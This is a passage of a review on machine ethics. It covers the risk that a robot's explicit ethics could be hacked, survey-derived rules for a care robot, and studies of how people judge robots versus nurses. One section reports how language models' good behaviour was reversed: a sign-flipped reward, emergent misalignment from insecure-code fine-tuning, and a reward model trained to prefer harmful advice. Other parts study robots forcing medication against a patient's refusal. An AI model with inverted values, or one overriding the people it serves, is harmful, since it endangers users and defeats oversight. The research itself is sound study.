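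Vanderelst and Winfield also leave out of this argument one of their own reasons for a separate layer, its ease of inspection. When the ethics is in a few rules, an attacker has less to change, but an inspector can more easily compare the rules with an approved copy. Spreading the ethics through the controller would make tampering more difficult, but also harder to detect.

### Does the argument hold for learned models?

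A language model has no line of code that sets its ethics, but something like the shell game has happened to one by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by researchers at OpenAI, reports that a bug reversed the sign of the reward during training. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed a second term, so the model kept writing natural language while being trained toward the lowest human ratings. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. *The AI Alignment Paradox* (West and Aydin, 2024) argues more generally that a model has to distinguish good from bad to behave well, and that the more cleanly it does so, the easier it may be to reverse. This is close to Vanderelst and Winfield's argument, though the paper does not cite them. It gives examples but does not measure whether better-behaved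 models are easier to reverse.

Research on emergent misalignment offers better evidence. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that further training on insecure code made language models behave badly on unrelated questions. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to internal features that models acquire from ordinary text and that are associated with characters such as villains. Adjusting single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. This resembles the shared machinery of the shell game, and such features can also be used for defence. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits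 a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a group of them during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

The closest parallel to the desirability value is a reward model, which gives each answer a single score that developers use to train other models. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained one to prefer harmful advice in a single field. In seven other fields, the share of pairs in which it preferred the harmful answer rose from 0% to 86% after training on medicine and to 97% after training on finance. A language model with the same base went from 25% to between 54% and 71%. This fits the idea that judgements are easier to reverse when one score sums them up, although Puri and Prakash had to measure preference differently in the two kinds of model. On broad, open-ended questions, the reward model chose the harmful answer only 17%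 or 37% of the time, so the reversal was far less complete than putting a minus sign in front of the score would make it. Puri and Prakash do not mention Vanderelst and Winfield in their survey of related work. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a warning that training on such narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training.

These findings support the claim that good and bad behaviour rely on the same mechanisms. They count against the claim that explicit ethics is uniquely vulnerable, since none of these models had a written ethical rule to change.

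### Does possible misuse outweigh the harm prevented?

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the risks are too great without estimating either the risks or the benefits. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan set out the benefits more fully. They defend artificial moral agents, machines that make ethical judgements and act on them without a person's input at the time. In their view, a machine may need ethics when doing nothing would allow harm, when it has to weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. In each case, this holds only if leaving the decision to a human would be too slow or otherwise unsuitable. They conclude that the case for building such machines is strong, but the nine objections they answer don't include hacking, the risk that changed Winfield's mind.

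Their main example is also weak. They say that driverless cars could save thousands of lives a year and will sometimes have to choose whom to hit. But safer driving would save nearly all of those lives, and it does not require explicit ethics. In *Machine Ethics*, their 2019 review of the field, Winfield, Michael and colleagues say that a machine that could reliably recognise such a dilemma and choose between the outcomes was far beyond the state of the art, and that the dilemma should not influence the design of cars.

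The review takes a more careful position than the 2018 paper, which it does not cite. Winfield and his co-authors want all machines that could do harm to be implicit ethical agents, with safeguards designed in, but they find it "by no means clear" that anyone should build explicit ethical agents. If someone does, they want a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society to examine the rules. The machine should also log every ethical decision, and reviewers should check all of them during a probationary period. These measures would hinder a dishonest manufacturer, a threat against which Vanderelst and Winfield had offered little protection. They would be less effective against a hacker who waited until probation ended. Reviewers would then go back to investigating accidents and near misses, so they might discover a changed rule only after it had put someone in danger.

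The balance of benefit and risk probably differs between kinds of robot. In a car, explicit ethics would add little to the benefits of safe driving, and an attacker who controlled a fleet could hurt many people at once, so there is a good case for leaving it out even if it adds little to what the attacker could do. Care robots are harder to judge. A robot that looks after an elderly man may do good by noticing that he is about to fall, or by weighing his health against his refusal to take a pill. To do this well, it would have to know his habits and weaknesses and have his trust, and someone would need the same things to manipulate him.

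## Who should decide what a care robot may do?

The Ethical Layer can enforce rules, but someone has to choose them. In a survey published in 2020, Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems of the Vienna University of Economics and Business took the role of developers choosing rules for a hypothetical care robot. Its patient, Annie, refuses to take her medicine. Accepting her refusal may harm her health, pressing her interferes with her autonomy, and telling someone intrudes on her privacy. Nurses and family carers already face this problem, and Vanderelst and Willems chose it partly to counter the idea that machine ethics is only about life and death.

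### Why ask people?

Some researchers have tried to derive a robot's rules from a philosophical framework, such as utilitarianism, Kant's ethics or the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Vanderelst and Willems object that these rules tend to be vague or inconsistent, or to need too much computation. People also disagree about which framework to start from. Other researchers have trained machine-learning systems to make moral judgements. Such a system can pick up biases from its training data, and even its developers may be unable to tell how it reached a decision.

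Vanderelst and Willems propose asking the patients, families, caregivers and health professionals affected. They argue that human norms arise in much the same way, when a large group settles on consistent trade-offs between competing values. If people are asked about specific actions in specific situations, developers can program their answers directly as rules that anyone can read and challenge. Survey results are also biased, because they depend on who answers, but the biases are easier to spot in a short list of rules than in a trained network. The approach works only if people agree enough to produce a consistent list, and the Annie survey tested whether they do.

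### Five rules for Annie's robot

Vanderelst and Willems recruited 304 survey respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They kept 223, dropping anyone who failed a control question or whose internet address was outside the United States or appeared more than once. They offered two lists of six actions. The privacy list included recording the refusal, telling a trusted person and telling the doctor. The autonomy list ran from repeating the request to physically restraining Annie.

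Respondents first ranked the actions in each list by how badly they violated her privacy or autonomy. To measure agreement, Vanderelst and Willems used Kendall's W. If m people rank n actions, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each action's total rank and the average total, then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if everybody gives the same ranking and 0 if every action ends up with the same total rank. It was 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy. With this many respondents, W is almost equal to the average correlation between two people's rankings, so two respondents picked at random would agree only loosely about privacy and somewhat more about autonomy. Vanderelst and Willems call the agreement mediocre.

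Respondents then read eight versions of the story, each with a different non-fatal condition that Annie would develop without her medicine, and selected the actions they thought permissible. The conditions ranged from mild vision impairment, with a disability weight of 0.003, to acute schizophrenia, with a weight of 0.778, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). Respondents allowed more when the condition was worse, and they accepted intrusions on privacy more readily than restrictions on autonomy. Agreement was above 75% for about half of the 96 combinations of action and condition. Allowing for how each person had ranked the actions did not increase agreement, so people's disagreement about what the robot may do did not come from different views of how intrusive each action was.

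Vanderelst and Willems drew five rules from the data:

1. The robot should always repeat the request to take the medicine.
2. It should never restrain a patient.
3. It should always take some action if the patient would otherwise develop acute schizophrenia.
4. If the condition is severe, it should record the refusal and inform the doctor, a trusted person or both.
5. If the condition is less severe, it should never restrict the patient's autonomy.

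### Do the rules follow from the answers?

Vanderelst and Willems set out to find rules that people accept almost unanimously, and 75% agreement is well short of that. Agreement on a yes-or-no question cannot fall below 50%, so 75% is halfway between an even split and unanimity.

The first and fourth rules also do not follow from the survey, because respondents judged what the robot may do, while these rules state what it should do. Someone who thinks the robot may tell Annie's doctor might be just as happy for it to keep quiet. The ban on restraint does follow, because the robot should not do what people consider impermissible. So does the third rule, since respondents agreed that doing nothing was unacceptable if Annie would develop acute schizophrenia.

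The rules are incomplete where a developer would most need them. Respondents did not agree on which restrictions of autonomy are acceptable when the condition is severe, or on whether mild intrusions on privacy are acceptable when it is not. The fourth rule covers the three worst conditions and the fifth covers the four mildest, which leaves one condition with no guidance beyond repeating the request and not restraining her. Even the first rule is incomplete, because it requires the robot to always repeat its request without specifying when to stop.

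The respondents were not quite the people Vanderelst and Willems had in mind either. Their median age was 34, and few worked in health care. People who depend on care may answer differently, judging by the title of a comparison of attitudes, *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots*. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about four kinds of care robot. They were generally positive, but more so about robots fetching supplies and doing heavy physical work than about tasks that need close personal contact.

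A better sample would not settle whether agreement makes a rule right. A patient's right to refuse treatment protects her from other people's views of what is good for her, so majority opinion alone cannot override it. Vanderelst and Willems answer this only in part, by saying that what a social group accepts sets the ethical boundaries for its members, human or robot. Their survey is better evidence of what people will accept than of what is right. This is useful because patients and staff may refuse to use a robot whose behaviour they find unacceptable.

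Vanderelst and Willems attribute some of the disagreement to the robot being hypothetical, since respondents had to guess what it was like and how well it worked. They expect more agreement about a real robot in a definite setting. They cite a survey in 27 European countries in which more than half the respondents wanted to ban robots from providing care, and contrast it with the generally positive attitudes of people who had met a working care robot. But this suggests that experience makes people more favourable to care robots, not that it makes them agree on what the robots should do. Two nurses who know exactly what a robot can do may still disagree about whether it should report Annie. If the rules depend on the setting, each hospital will want its own, which would bring back the adjustable ethics settings that Vanderelst and Winfield had warned against.

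### Can robots borrow the rules for nurses?

Developers would need fewer surveys if they could reuse the rules that already govern human caregivers. This depends on ethical equivalence, the hypothesis that people judge an action the same way whether a robot or a human performs it. Vanderelst, Willems, Corinne Jorgenson and Ali Ozkes tested the hypothesis in six studies, four at the University of Cincinnati and two at the University of Hamburg, and published them together in 2023. Respondents judged whether actions by robots and by human caregivers were acceptable and ethical. The team found little evidence against equivalence and concluded that norms for robots can follow the norms between humans. But a survey can easily miss a modest difference, so finding little evidence against equivalence supports it less strongly than finding evidence for it would.

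In 2024 the group did find a difference, after running two more online experiments and reanalysing data from *How Humans Judge Machines*, a 2021 book by César Hidalgo and colleagues. Respondents generally rated a robot's actions as slightly less ethical than a human's, though the size of the gap varied by scenario. Vanderelst and his co-authors considered the differences minor and again concluded that rules for robots could come from existing guidelines for people.

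However, an average across scenarios can hide differences in how people judge humans and machines. *How Humans Judge Machines* reports that people judge humans more harshly than machines when an action is unfair, which may partly cancel out cases where they judge machines more harshly. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) reports that people tend to judge machines by results and humans by their perceived intentions, so similar average ratings could come from quite different reasoning.

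Another experiment by the same group found a more substantial gap. For *Virtual Assistants are Unlikely to Reduce Patient Non-Disclosure*, Jorgenson, Ozkes and colleagues (2024) asked 300 Americans about Robert, an elderly patient. Either a nurse or a virtual assistant, a program that talks with patients, takes his medical history, concludes that he may be suicidal, in an abusive relationship or carrying a contagious illness, and then reports it or seeks outside help. Each respondent rated the same story with both actors, and the assistant scored about one point lower on a seven-point scale. The best-rated and worst-rated situations differed by 0.9 points, so who acted mattered about as much as what the problem was.

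The score probably overstates the difference in ethical judgement. It averaged answers to nine questions, including whether respondents liked the actor and would hire or promote it. Someone can prefer human nurses without thinking the assistant did anything wrong. Respondents also rated both versions in turn, which may have encouraged them to look for a contrast.

### When people judge robots more harshly

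The experiments in *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2022), led by researchers in Finland, come closer to Annie's case. They use a story in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient. The nurse, who is either a human or a robot, knows the medicine is not absolutely necessary and either forces it on the patient or respects the refusal. Each participant read one version and rated the decision on a ten-question scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much lower the robot's decision to force the medicine scored than the human's.

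| Participants | What varied besides the nurse and the decision | Robot's shortfall when it used force |
|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
| 267 library visitors | Whether the patient was alive the next day | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |
| 500 people online | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | 1.44 |

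When the nurse respected the refusal, people judged the robot and the human almost equally. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from a general dislike of robots, or from questions such as whether the action was "inhumane", a word that might seem to suit a machine. Either should have lowered the robot's score whatever it did.

Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish homes for the elderly, aged 69 to 97, about the version in which the robot uses force. The patient's loss of autonomy upset them most, and some became so absorbed in it that they forgot about the robot. Some thought a human nurse would be worse than the robot, because she would know what she was doing, but many others said that a human could at least explain her reasons or show some empathy. One woman of 73 pointed out that a human nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant.

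The results fit Vanderelst's better than they first seem to. His group found that the difference depends on the scenario, and the Finnish experiments suggest that it is large for forced treatment. A survey that mixes forced treatment with milder actions would find a small average difference, even if people objected strongly to force by a robot.

But overriding the patient cannot be the whole explanation. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight later experiments, with 5,837 participants, about a doctor who decides whether to turn off a comatose patient's life support. People approved less of turning it off when the doctor was an AI, by 0.76 points in an English-language sample and 0.52 in a Czech one. They judged human and AI doctors alike when the doctor kept it on. People preferred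 turning it off overall, whereas with forced medication the gap had appeared for the decision they disliked.

In another of these experiments, the patient was conscious and asking to die, so the doctor was following his wishes. The robot still scored lower than the human in three of the four situations, including a lethal sedation. The exception was withdrawing a respirator, where the difference was too small to be statistically significant. (The paper's abstract says that the gap disappeared for active euthanasia, but its results for lethal sedation show otherwise.)

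Doubts about the machine's ability explain some of the gap. When the story described both doctors as highly competent, people approved almost equally of either one turning off life support, but they now rated the robot 0.47 points lower than the human for keeping it on. They also slightly preferred an AI that could explain its decision, though this accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their ratings. Laakasuo and colleagues admit that no existing theory predicts which decisions will produce a gap.

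Findings conflict on whether a robot's appearance also affects people's ethical judgements of it. Willems, Vanderelst and colleagues reported in 2022 that making a public-service robot look more human did not change these judgements. In a University of Helsinki study, described in Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*, people judged the same decision in a life-and-death dilemma to be less ethical when a humanoid robot made it than when a human or a traditional-looking robot did. Malle and Scheutz (2016), in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, also used a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several. When the robot looked mechanical, people blamed humans more for acting and robots more for failing to act, but this difference did not appear with a humanoid robot. The stakes may explain some of the conflict, since public services rarely involve choosing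 who dies, but they cannot explain why the results of the two life-and-death studies differ.

A lower rating only matters to a developer if it turns an acceptable action into an unacceptable one. Copying the rules for nurses is probably safe when the robot repeats a request, but much less safe when it uses force. Psychiatric staff sometimes restrain and sedate patients to stop them from harming themselves. A robot programmed with the same rules would be allowed to do this too, although Annie's respondents rejected restraint by a robot for all eight conditions. Human rules are a reasonable starting point, but developers should check them with patients wherever the robot could override someone's wishes.

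### Would patients tell a machine more?

There can also be an ethical reason to use a machine. Patients often hide things from doctors and nurses because they fear being judged, and this can damage their health. Jorgenson and colleagues argue that if patients would tell a virtual assistant more, using one could be morally necessary. Their first three surveys, all of University of Cincinnati students, tested whether people would disclose more to a virtual assistant.

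The first survey, of 113 students, confirmed that imagining a visit to the doctor could bring out embarrassment. Students were least comfortable giving their social history, which included sexual behaviour and drug use. They rated their comfort with this topic at about 1.9 out of 5, compared with 3.4 or more for every other topic, and expected to be less truthful about it.

In the second survey, 77 students chose between a doctor and a virtual assistant. They preferred the doctor on every topic except social history, where they had no clear preference on average. However, few students were neutral, and most strongly preferred one or the other.

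The third survey asked 144 students directly how truthful they would be. They expected to be slightly less truthful with the assistant, by about a quarter of a point. It made no clear difference whether the information was for their own care or for an employer who could fire them for false answers. For sexual history, where the case for a machine is strongest, the estimate favoured the assistant by half a point but was not statistically significant.

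Jorgenson and colleagues conclude that virtual assistants are unlikely to make patients more open. They suggest this is because an assistant is only useful if it passes on what it learns, so patients who tell it something are indirectly telling the doctor. They also conclude that the assistants' overall ethical effect is probably negative once risks such as bias and loss of privacy are counted.

An earlier experiment by Lucas and colleagues seemed to show the opposite. People were more willing to disclose things to a virtual interviewer if they believed it was running by itself than if they believed a person was controlling it. Jorgenson and colleagues reply that the effect was small, about half a point on a scale from −3 to 3, and that talking to a hidden person through a virtual figure may be more awkward than talking to a doctor face to face. The criticism is fair, but Lucas and colleagues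 put people in an interview, whereas the Cincinnati students only predicted what they would do.

In a more recent experiment, published in *Nature Health*, 500 participants described simulated symptoms of an unusual headache or a flu-like illness. According to Developments Today's *AI Triage Has a Human Bottleneck*, those who believed that an AI chatbot would read their report gave less detail than those who expected a doctor, and their reports were less useful for judging how urgent the case was. This supports the Cincinnati result by measuring behaviour instead of predictions. Neither complaint is embarrassing, though, so the experiment does not test whether people reveal secrets more readily to a machine.

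The evidence is against replacing the doctor or nurse with an assistant for everyone, but it is weaker against letting patients choose. In the third survey, students who felt more comfortable with the assistant also expected to be more truthful with it, and the second survey found that some people strongly preferred it. A clinic that let each patient choose might learn more from those people without learning less from the rest.
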